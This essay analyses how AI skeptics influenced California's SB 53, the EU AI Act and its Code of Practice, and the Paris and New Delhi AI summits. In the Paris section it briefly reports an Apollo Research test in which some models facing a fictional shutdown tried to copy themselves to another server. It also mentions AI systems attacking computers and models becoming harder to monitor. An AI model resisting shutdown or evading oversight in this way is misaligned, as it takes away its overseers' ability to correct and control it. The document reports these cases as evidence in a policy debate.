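Li's larger opportunity came after the veto. Newsom asked her, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes to advise him on AI guardrails. Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court, led the Carnegie Endowment, and Chayes was dean of computing at Berkeley. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024), Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus of Carnegie urged supporters of safety rules to learn from the defeat and tailor their next attempt. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng called the veto a victory but praised a plan by Dawn Song of Berkeley and others to increase research on risks and transparency about models. Klaus and Song later helped write the advisers' report.

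The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on June 17, 2025. Rishi Bommasani, who had worked with Kapoor on marginal risk, and Scott Singer of Carnegie were its lead writers, and Raji was among the other contributors. They took no position on any particular bill.

The report mainly recommended transparency, because developers knew far more about their models than governments or customers did. It said developers should disclose how they acquired data, what safety and security measures they took, how they tested models before release, and what effects the models had afterwards. Companies might describe their own work too favourably, so the report also called for outside evaluation. It recommended legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith, since a company can otherwise ban them or threaten to sue.

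The report proposed a system for reporting failures after release, like those for aircraft and medicines. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. Whistleblowers would need protection because employees may see a danger before outsiders do. The report suggested that legislators consider extending this protection to contractors and to people who report conduct that is dangerous but legal.

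On severe risks, the report was closer to SB 1047's supporters than Li's article had been. It said that evidence had grown since the March draft that models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that developers might lose control of their models. It said it was uncertain whether the most extreme warnings were right, but that inaction would be very harmful if they were. It argued that governments can have evidence of a danger before a disaster, just as people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. It also cited tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden known dangers from the public.

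Li and Raji had both criticised policies built around catastrophe, for different reasons, but both put their names to a report that treated catastrophic risk as a proper subject for regulation. The report kept only one part of the skeptics' case, the demand for evidence, which had been an argument against acting, and used it to argue for making companies produce that evidence.

### What entered SB 53

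Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California report | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Publish a redacted plan | Disclose safety and security practices | Large developers publish a plan and follow it |
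| Tests before release | Keep detailed records | Disclose testing | Large developers publish a summary |
| Outside scrutiny | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluation and protection for researchers | Large developers disclose any outside evaluation; no required audit or protection for researchers |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life; the public can report too |
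| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Protection, with wide coverage to consider | Mainly employees who work on safety risks |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not recommended | None |
| Release with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban recommended | No ban |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not recommended | None |
| Board of Frontier Models | Created | Not recommended | None |
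| Largest penalties | 10% to 30% of computing cost, plus damages | No amount recommended | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have let the state punish a company for releasing a model without reasonable safeguards. SB 53 mostly punishes a company for failing to publish its plan, breaking its own promises, hiding an incident or making false statements about risk. A developer with a weak plan can comply by publishing it and doing what it describes. For a company that spends $200 million on training, the maximum penalty for a first harmful violation fell from $20 million to $1 million.

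The report clearly influenced the wording of SB 53. The law's opening findings name the working group and repeat almost exactly its principle that "targeted interventions" should balance AI's benefits against material risks. When Newsom signed the bill, his office said the law built on the group's recommendations.

The working group's report can explain only part of SB 53, because some of the bill predates it. Wiener had put CalCompute and whistleblower protection into the bill by the end of February 2025, before the working group published even a draft. Both provisions came from SB 1047, and Lofgren had supported them. Wiener added safety plans and incident reports in July, after the final report, but SB 1047 had contained versions of those too. Large AI companies had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, which made a law requiring them easier to accept. Anthropic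 endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

Wiener could have worked out from the veto alone that a second bill needed weaker duties, but he needed the report to show approval from experts whom Newsom had chosen. The report also let Newsom sign a law about catastrophic risk without appearing to reverse himself. California might still have passed a transparency law with a different panel, but Newsom would have found it harder to refuse mandatory audits if his advisers had recommended them. Li shares responsibility for the report's influence with Cuéllar, Chayes and the report's writers.

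SB 53 did not bring back the shutdown duty or the liability for damages that Li had opposed in her *Fortune* article. But it kept the computing threshold she had called arbitrary, and it still does nothing about bias or deepfakes. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury, or the damage could exceed $1 billion. Legislators also departed from the report by adding a revenue threshold, since the report had expressed caution about rules that depend on a company's general size.

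California's next decisions will test the report's plan to gather evidence first and adjust the rules later. From January 1, 2027, SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. The emergency services office and the attorney general must also start publishing yearly summaries of reports from developers and whistleblowers. Restoring audits or a shutdown duty would require the legislature to pass another bill. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor would decide whether to sign it.

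## What did skeptics change in the EU AI Act?

In 2023, the EU debated whether its AI Act should restrain the developers of AI models or only the people who use them. California's legislators had the same argument, but in the EU some of the skeptics wanted the law to cover developers. AI ethics critics asked for binding rules on general-purpose models, and the final Act contains them. But other groups also pushed for those rules, and the strictest ones now deal mostly with catastrophes, which the critics thought should not be the starting point for policy.

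### A law about uses

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 to regulate uses of AI. The Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Lower-risk uses, such as chatbots, mostly need a notice that people are dealing with AI, and the rest have no new duties. A model like GPT-4 did not fit this scheme because it has no fixed use. Under the Commission's draft, a firm that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have had to meet the high-risk rules, while the model's developer would have had almost no duties. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models.

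### Ethics critics ask for more rules

The AI Now Institute's *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (April 2023) argued that the Act should cover these models. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, Timnit Gebru of DAIR and five colleagues wrote it. Another 57 people and institutions signed it, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

Their main argument was that some harms come from the model itself. A model can pick up hateful language and stereotypes from its training data, and it can memorise people's phone numbers and medical documents. A firm that builds a product on the model usually can't inspect that data, so it can't fix the faults. They therefore called for duties on developers, starting with data collection. They also wanted a definition broad enough to include more mundane systems than chatbots, such as statistical models that governments adapt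 to allocate welfare benefits. They warned against relying on a few narrow tests, which companies could pass without making their models much safer.

The brief's most specific criticism was of a loophole in the Council's version of the Act. The Act gave developers some duties, but they could escape them by ruling out high-risk uses in the model's instructions, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. The critics compared such instructions to privacy notices, which rarely tell people how companies use their data. A large developer could add one sentence and leave all the legal responsibility to smaller firms.

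None of this depended on AI escaping human control. The brief used present harms to support rules on developers, which contradicts Ng's argument for regulating only applications.

The brief appeared eight months before negotiators agreed on the Act, early enough to have influenced it. But EU lawmakers were already considering general-purpose AI. Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* points out that the Council had introduced language on it the year before, and the brief itself noted reports that Parliament was considering duties for developers. West partly credited ChatGPT, telling NBC Washington that attention to generative AI had given the clause "greater visibility" (*Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge*). People who feared catastrophe also wanted the Act to cover these models, and the Future of Life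 Institute (2023) sent negotiators its own recommendations that summer.

The Act's wording is also weak evidence of the brief's influence. The brief called the risks of general-purpose models "inherently systemic", meaning that they affect whole populations as well as individuals. The final Act uses "systemic risk" for dangers specific to the most advanced models. The change that best fits the brief is the end of the disclaimer loophole, since the final duties apply to a model whatever its developer says about its uses. But any rules attached to models rather than uses would have closed that loophole, whoever proposed them.

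### France, Germany and Italy object

Near the end of negotiations in November 2023, Germany, France and Italy, the three largest EU countries, tried to weaken the rules. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation (general-purpose) models, according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have had to publish model cards, short technical descriptions of their models. Euractiv (2023) reported that developers would have faced no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself" (quoted in TechInformed).

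Innovation-first skeptics made much the same case, mainly to protect open models. LeCun and the French digital minister, Barrot, had both signed Mozilla's statement on openness only weeks before the joint paper. But that statement did not ask governments to exempt models from binding rules, and Kak had signed it too. Ng's statement to the Senate came a month after the joint paper, too late to influence it.

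The three governments could make their argument without a skeptic's help because the Commission had built its 2021 draft on the idea that risk depends on use. This let them present their position as a defence of the original law. They also had companies to protect. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany both built foundation models and pressed for lighter rules. The governments would very likely have written the paper for commercial and industrial policy reasons even if LeCun had never commented on regulation.

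### What each side got

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the EU published the Act in July 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models combine demands from several sides.

| Rule | Models covered | Whose position it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model and inform firms that build on it | All, except open-source models without systemic risk | AI ethics critics; the exemption fits the case for open models |
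| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | All | Copyright holders, and critics who wanted openness about data |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Those with systemic risk | People who feared catastrophe |
| Use a code of practice to show compliance | All, but voluntary | France, Germany and Italy, in part |

The three governments got the code they wanted, but binding duties back it. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the power took effect.

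The AI Now brief had no separate proposal for open-source AI, as Open Future noted in *AI Now Institute policy brief on GPAI* (2023), so the Act's open-source exemption must have come from elsewhere. Both open-source researchers and companies that released open models wanted it, so it is hard to say how much the researchers contributed. The exemption is also limited, because open models with systemic risk have the same duties as closed ones.

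The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order and California's bills. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

The definition of systemic risk matters more than the number. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) divides the definition into three parts. The risk must threaten something important, such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, be able to spread at scale to the products built on the model, and be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models.

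That last condition excludes much of what the ethics critics cared about. Hacker and colleagues think the prevailing reading is that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others, which is close to the idea of marginal risk. Help with making a biological weapon may qualify, but discrimination may not, however widespread it is, if older models produce just as much of it. They think this is a mistake, and cite fake nude images, which people have made with image models far from the frontier. They would let the EU limit the heaviest duties to a few models for practical reasons, but without implying that only those models can do systemic harm.

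### Which risks must companies assess?

The Act left the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Nine chairs and vice-chairs led the work on the Code's safety chapter. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, but nobody who had led the AI Now brief.

The dispute peaked in March 2025, when the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice put discrimination and privacy on a list of optional risks. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology criticized this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The list also included sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

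Rights groups, including CDT Europe and ARTICLE 19, protested in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They answered three arguments for the draft:

- Companies could comply easily because many already used similar safety frameworks. The letter replied that all but one of those frameworks failed to deal meaningfully with human rights.
- Rights risks arise more clearly in finished products than in models. The letter replied that the Act makes developers responsible for systemic risks even when other firms have duties too.
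- Systemic risks must result from advanced capabilities. The letter called this a misreading of the Act and cited the legislators who had negotiated it, who had just sent the Commission a similar complaint.

The letter also said the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign. The signatories included two AI safety groups, The Future Society and Pour Demain, so the dispute did not divide people who cared about rights from people who feared catastrophe.

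The final version came out in July 2025 as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies that sign it must always assess four risks from models with systemic risk:

1. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Loss of human control over a model.
3. Large-scale cyberattacks.
4. Harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

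Fundamental rights are no longer optional in the way they were in March, though they are not a fifth item. Companies must list possible risks of five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights. The examples they must consider include discrimination, privacy and both kinds of sexual image.

Suppose a company finds that its newest model gives lower marks to job applications with foreign-sounding names. The company has to list discrimination as a possible risk, then ask whether the risk is specific to the model's advanced capabilities. If older models mark applications just as unfairly, the company can conclude that the risk isn't systemic, and the safety chapter requires no further work on it. There is no such exemption for cyberattacks. The company has to imagine how an attack might happen, test the model, usually have outside evaluators test it too, and add safeguards if the risk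 is unacceptable. Hacker and colleagues call this difference a "fundamental rights gap".

The rights groups still changed the text. They had asked for these risks to be in the list of types of systemic risk, and the final list includes them. The timing and wording of the change are consistent with their letter having influenced it. But the legislators who had negotiated the Act wanted the same change, and the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, so the chairs had strong reasons to back down even without the letter.

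Safety groups have since come to defend the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Future Society, Pour Demain, CeSIA and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to enforce the Code fully. They cited models' hacking abilities and incidents in which AI systems had attacked European computers. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers report about themselves.

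### The delays fell on present harms

The best defence of the Code's narrow list is that other parts of the Act deal with discrimination. A firm that sells a biased recruitment tool has to meet the high-risk rules, whatever the model's developer does. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that would postpone those rules. It wanted the new dates to depend on when supporting measures were ready, but the final text has fixed dates, according to the law firm A&O Shearman (2026). Parliament approved the amendments on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

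The EU delayed its rules for uses such as recruitment and credit from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. The timetable for the general-purpose model rules did not change. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

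The amendments did address some present harms. From December 2, 2026, they ban AI tools that make sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. Campaigners had long complained about such images, but Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had recently produced them in large numbers on X, and that scandal would probably have led to the ban without the campaigners. The amendments also give companies a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

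The official reason for the delay was practical. European standards bodies were supposed to explain in technical detail how to comply with the high-risk rules. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). National authorities were not ready either.

The EU also faced economic pressure. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo connects the amendments to a warning by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, that regulation was hurting Europe's competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) agrees that the Act overregulates but considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time.

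The skeptics' arguments don't explain why the EU postponed its rules for AI applications but kept those for models. Ng wanted governments to regulate applications, not models, and the ethics critics wanted them to regulate both. Missing standards and worries about competitiveness would have been enough on their own to cause the delay.

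## Did skeptics set the agenda of the 2025 Paris summit?

Skeptics helped plan the AI summit that France hosted in February 2025 and supplied some of its best-known lines. But France would probably have left catastrophic risk out of the summit even without them. In November 2023 it tried to weaken the EU's rules for AI models, only weeks after signing a declaration in Britain that such models could do catastrophic harm.

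The summit series began at Bletchley Park, where the British government gathered officials, companies and researchers to discuss the misuse of frontier models and the loss of human control over them. Some people objected to that focus from the start. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who attended, later called it "really problematic". On the opening day, US vice president Kamala Harris gave a speech in London in which she described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not "existential for him". The White House was therefore using the present-harms framing before France began planning its summit.

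South Korea held the second summit, mostly online. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) points out that this summit dropped "safety" from the name and added innovation and inclusion as main themes. Sixteen companies still promised at the summit to publish plans for managing severe risks before the summit in France.

| Summit | Themes | Declaration | Who signed | Place of catastrophic risk |
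|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of frontier models | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Central |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusion | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU, without China | Shared with the other themes |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, global governance | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK | None, though the text praises the earlier summits' work on safety |
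| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven pillars, mostly about development and access | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 86 countries at first, including the US, UK and China | No pillar of its own. The nearest is secure and trusted AI |

### LeCun and the French AI Commission

In September 2023 the French government appointed 15 experts to an AI Commission. Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI, chaired it with the economist Philippe Aghion. The members included LeCun, then at Meta; Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral; Joëlle Barral of Google; and Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised Mistral. Varoquaux (2024), another member, counts eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society in the talk *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*.

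The French AI Commission's *AI: Our Ambition for France*, published in March 2024, answered no to the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" but advised vigilance. It said that today's AI would not end humanity, and that threats to the whole species were hypothetical and "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach". Citing a RAND study, it said that generative AI did not appear to make biological weapons easier to produce than an online search did. The commission was more worried about power concentrating in a few companies and countries, and about the loss of languages and cultures.

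The commissioners did not dismiss the subject altogether. They wanted France to be able to test the most advanced systems to spot new risks early. They also told readers to prepare for machines that surpass humans in many areas, though they expected this to happen gradually. The bad future they described included manipulated voters, displaced workers and a handful of rich companies, but not machines that people were unable to switch off.

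The AI commission's members do not seem to have studied the opposing case very closely. Their report describes the 2023 extinction statement, but the footnote cites the pause letter. Critics complained in a draft *Counter-Expertise to the AI Commission Report* that the commission had disregarded the views of many AI experts without giving a reason.

Like LeCun, the commission concluded that open models pose no significant extra risk compared with closed ones. The commissioners accepted that open models could cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make fake sexual images easier to create. But people could already download models that did both, so the commissioners reasoned that restricting new ones would not reduce the risk. NTIA made a similar argument four months later, and the objection about a rising baseline applies to both arguments.

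It is impossible to say how much of this came from LeCun, because the members gave the text their "general approval" as a majority consensus without recording who had argued for what. Mensch had a direct commercial reason to want the same passages on open models. LeCun certainly had access and probably had some effect on the text, but the government had chosen mostly members who were likely to agree with him.

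### From the report to the programme

Bouverot was finishing the report when an aide to President Emmanuel Macron called to offer her the job of organising the summit. She accepted, and much of what the commission had proposed for the summit became its programme.

| The commission's proposal, March 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| An international fund for public-interest AI, with about €500 million a year | A public-interest theme and a new foundation, Current AI, with $400 million at launch and a target of $2.5 billion over five years |
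| An international project to assess AI's effects on work | A future-of-work theme and a planned network of observatories |
| International funding for shared data and an open ecosystem | A theme on innovation and culture |
| Common standards and tests for safe AI | A theme on trust in AI |
| A World AI Organization with power to set binding standards | A theme on global governance, but no organization |
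| A promise by large investors in computing power to give developing countries 1% of it | No such promise in the final statement |

Current AI's target works out at $500 million a year, almost exactly the size of the fund the commission had proposed. The commission's report came out eleven months before the summit and its proposals match most of the summit's themes, so it easily passes the tests of timing and wording. But it is weak evidence that outsiders persuaded the government, because ministers chose the commissioners and Macron then chose one of the two chairs to carry out their ideas. He either ignored their most ambitious idea, the World AI Organization, or could not find enough countries to support it.

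Bouverot explained her choices in July 2024 on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). She said the word "safety" tended to focus people on risks and stop them from being "on the front foot". Two summits had already collected voluntary commitments from companies, and she wanted concrete projects instead. People from countries without an AI industry kept telling her they needed computing power, data and training. She doubted that a summit about frontier models or red teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) would mean much to ordinary citizens, and she preferred to talk about detecting cancer and improving schools.

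Bouverot also said that officials should look at how people use models in particular industries, such as airlines, and apply procedures there. Ng had told the Senate much the same, but she didn't mention him, and France had already taken this position over the AI Act.

### Li's three principles

Fei-Fei Li gave the opening speech at the Grand Palais on February 10, 2025. A few days earlier she had published three principles for AI policy, which Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on 'science'* summarises. She wanted policy to be based on "science, not science fiction", meaning what AI can do now rather than visions of utopia or apocalypse, to be pragmatic rather than ideological, and to help the whole AI ecosystem, including universities and open-source developers. In the speech, she asked for investment in an ecosystem where academics and the public sector could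 work alongside big companies, according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers*.

Li supported the first principle by saying that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness. That is a good reason not to write laws that assume AI could resent people, but it has little bearing on most of the dangers that governments had discussed at Bletchley, because a model can help someone design a weapon without being conscious. A principle of following the science also gives no guidance when scientists disagree about what AI will be able to do in three years.

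Li's speech came too late to set the agenda. Bouverot had renamed the summit and described its main tracks by July 2024. On the day Li spoke, Bouverot told the same audience that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world", as China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) reported. Both women spoke of "science fiction", but skeptics have called fears of AI that for years, so neither needed to borrow the phrase from the other. The organisers had already decided what the summit was about, and Li, who agreed with them and gave the first speech, contributed her reputation as a famous scientist.

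Li was less dismissive of catastrophe in her California report, whose first draft came out the following month.

### A place for ethics researchers and unions

Alondra Nelson was better placed than Li to influence the programme because she sat on the summit's steering committee. She also spoke at Macron's dinner for leaders on February 10, with Vice President JD Vance in the audience. In the speech, published as *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025), she rejected the ideas that AI exists to increase efficiency, that countries must choose between safety and progress, and that public benefits will come automatically. She said people whose lives AI could transform should have a real part in directing it. Unlike Li, she did not suggest that anyone's fears were fiction.

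The public-interest track was close to what Nelson asked for. Martin Tisné, who works in philanthropy and had been one of the commission's few civil-society members, led the track and then chaired Current AI. Bouverot planned for governments to provide half of the foundation's money, with companies and philanthropists splitting the rest. It would fund things the market neglects, such as data in languages with few speakers and smaller models that need less computing power. The final statement also announced a platform to support digital public goods, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* reported.

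Workers' representatives were also prominent at the summit. Christy Hoffman, who leads the international union federation UNI Global Union, spoke in the opening session and warned that AI would increase inequality if workers had no say in its use (Milmo 2025, *'Engine of inequality'*). Bouverot, who had consulted unions while planning the summit, pointed to Germany's high-level talks between employers and unions as a model. The commission had made such talks one of its main recommendations a year before.

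If skeptics influenced the summit, they most likely did so in these tracks, because Mistral gained little from union consultation or from datasets in rare languages. Still, the AI ethics critics usually want enforceable rules, and although the summit stopped discussing extinction, it gave them a foundation, some studies and a good deal of sympathetic language. Macron also moved away from them in his speech. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* notes that he described the European approach to AI without fundamental rights or the other ideas that had defined it since 2020.

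### The statement and the speech

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) called for wider access to AI, less market concentration, better jobs and attention to AI's energy use. It commended the safety work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "noted" the promises companies had made there. It did not mention catastrophic risk or the *International AI Safety Report*, which was led by Bengio, backed by 30 countries and published less than two weeks earlier. A commentary on the website of eTrade for all, a trade and development partnership, welcomed the end of "Bletchley's AI risk focus". It also described the choice to call the text a statement as a sign of reduced ambition.

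The signatories included 61 countries, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*, but not the United States or Britain. Their reasons were nearly opposite. The British government said the text did not deal adequately with national security and was too vague about global governance, while the Americans objected to the whole idea of more regulation.

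Vance made that clear on February 11. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, but about "AI opportunity". The future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He set out four priorities, which Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes at length:

1. American AI should remain the world's "gold standard" and other countries' first choice.
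2. Governments should avoid excessive regulation, which could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".
3. AI should be free of ideological bias and of use for authoritarian censorship.
4. AI should create jobs for American workers.

Vance also warned European governments against "tightening the screws" on American companies, and told his audience to be suspicious when a large incumbent asks for safety rules. He dismissed some present harms as readily as distant ones. He said that AI "will never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who worried about replacing workers had missed the point, which put him at odds with most of the summit's labour track.

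Vance cited no skeptic in support of these views, and he had little need to, because President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order three weeks earlier. The French organisers and the Americans both wanted less talk of danger, but the French replaced it with an agreement on inclusion and sustainability, which Vance's government would not sign.

### "No evidence of that risk today"

People who feared catastrophe had expected this. Before the summit, Stuart Russell said the organisers had downgraded safety and France seemed to be promising companies lenient treatment. Bengio said he fully supported spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries, but thought losing control of AI would be so serious that governments should take precautions without waiting for scientists to agree. Afterwards he said the summit had missed an opportunity to face the risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a "missed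 opportunity" and asked for more urgency because he expected extremely capable AI within a few years.

Some of the criticism appeared on the website of Stanford HAI, the institute Li co-founded. *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* objected to "this demotion of safety concerns to an afterthought". It agreed with her that conscious machines are science fiction, but considered it a troubling moment to neglect safety. It also reported that Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit.

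Bouverot replied that safety was still one of five themes, that the summit could not solve everything, and that she wanted to work from whatever scientific consensus existed. The programme did not mention AI escaping human control because, she said, "there's no evidence of that risk today".

Bouverot's answer was close to what Bengio's report said about the systems of early 2025. The report found broad agreement that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape control, but wide disagreement among experts about the next several years, which was the period the critics were asking about. In December 2024 the testing organisation Apollo Research had given leading models a fictional scenario in which someone was about to shut them down, and some of them tried to copy themselves to another server. The copying could not have worked, so it was an early warning sign and not a danger in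 itself. Bouverot's answer would have been much harder to give after the OpenAI break-in of July 2026.

Her argument about voluntary commitments has a more practical flaw. She was right that new promises would have added little, but the companies in Seoul had set the French summit as their own deadline for publishing safety plans. Paris was therefore the obvious place to ask which companies had published plans and whether the plans were any good. Bouverot had said in 2024 that she wanted to "take stock" of the commitments, but the leaders' statement only noted that they existed. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, had warned that without such follow-up the commitments might be "just empty words".

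### What France wanted anyway

Pouget described most of the Paris summit seven months before it took place and attributed it to French interests. Macron had promoted open AI since 2018 and had long wanted a European "third way" between the United States and China. France also had Mistral, a promising company recently valued at $2 billion, whose strategy relied heavily on open models. Rules based on extreme risk threatened that strategy. The French commission described one American rule, which required cloud companies to report foreigners who trained powerful models, as an attempt to slow down other countries and spy on their industries.

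Macron treated the summit as a chance to promote France. He announced €109 billion of investment in AI and 35 sites for data centres, according to UnHerd (2025), and the organisers held a business day at Station F, a Paris campus for start-ups. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* calls AI's future a political issue, "one of sovereignty", in its introduction. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, which campaigns against extinction risk, complained that the summit looked like "a French industry fair".

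Industrial policy explains the support for open models, the investment and the loss of interest in frontier risks. The concern for workers, poor countries and the environment was useful to France too. Pouget observed that most governments worried more about missing AI's benefits than about its dangers, so a summit on access would attract allies that a summit on catastrophe would not. The environmental theme made France look good because the country gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Macron told investors "Plug, baby, plug," in reply to Trump's slogan about drilling for oil.

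France would very likely have held a similar summit even if LeCun had refused to join the commission and Li had stayed in California. Mensch would still have been on the commission, and Macron would still have wanted to attract data centres. The skeptics had more influence on the parts of the summit that France needed less. Without people like Tisné and Nelson, the public-interest track might have produced only a paragraph in the statement, without a foundation or $400 million to support it.

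### New Delhi goes further

India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one a year later, the first in the series held outside the richer countries. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) contrasts the New Delhi summit's focus on development and practical uses with the attention that earlier summits, including Paris, gave to frontier risks. Grouping Paris with the earlier summits reflects Bletchley's influence on the series but misdescribes Bouverot's programme. She gave a keynote speech in New Delhi, which covered both safety and sustainability, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale*.

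The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", including access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, training, and secure and trusted AI (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). So India kept the Paris approach and gave even more weight to development. It also kept the business fair. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports a "$200 billion boost" from the event.

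India's declaration drew more signatures than France's. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 86 countries and two international organisations on February 21, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91. The United States and Britain signed this time. The text was easy to sign because its principles are voluntary, as CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* explains, and it stresses respect for national sovereignty.

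India's government wanted investment and access to AI, and its agenda for the New Delhi summit was much like France's, even though it didn't have LeCun, Li or the French commission to write it. The comparison is imperfect because India had helped to run the Paris summit and could have picked up some of its ideas there. But Britain, South Korea, France and India each chose a theme that suited them as host, and that pattern explains the summits' retreat from catastrophic risk better than any expert's argument does.

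## Have present harms and development shaped UN work on AI?

Human rights and development dominated the UN's documents on AI until 2026, and catastrophe had only a small place in them. Skeptics supplied some of the wording, but the UN's membership explains the emphasis better. Britain and France could choose whom to invite to their summits, whereas every country takes part at the UN, and most are developing countries. A bloc of 134 of them, out of 193 UN members, negotiated on AI together, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

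Human rights cover much the same ground as the present-harms framing. If an algorithm rejects job applicants because they are women, the present harm that a critic sees is also what a UN lawyer calls a breach of the right to non-discrimination. Development is about unequal access to the computing power, data and skills that AI requires. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN set up in 2025, reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. AI developers cater for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak.

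Concern about present harms can conflict with the goal of development. If hospitals in a poor country start using an American system to read X-rays, a development official might see patients who now get a diagnosis, while a present-harms critic might ask whether anyone has tested the system on local patients and what the hospitals will do if the company raises its price. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who founded the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, made a similar argument in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), writing that Western AI was unsuited to African problems, held back local products and left the continent dependent on foreign software.

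### The advisory body and its survey

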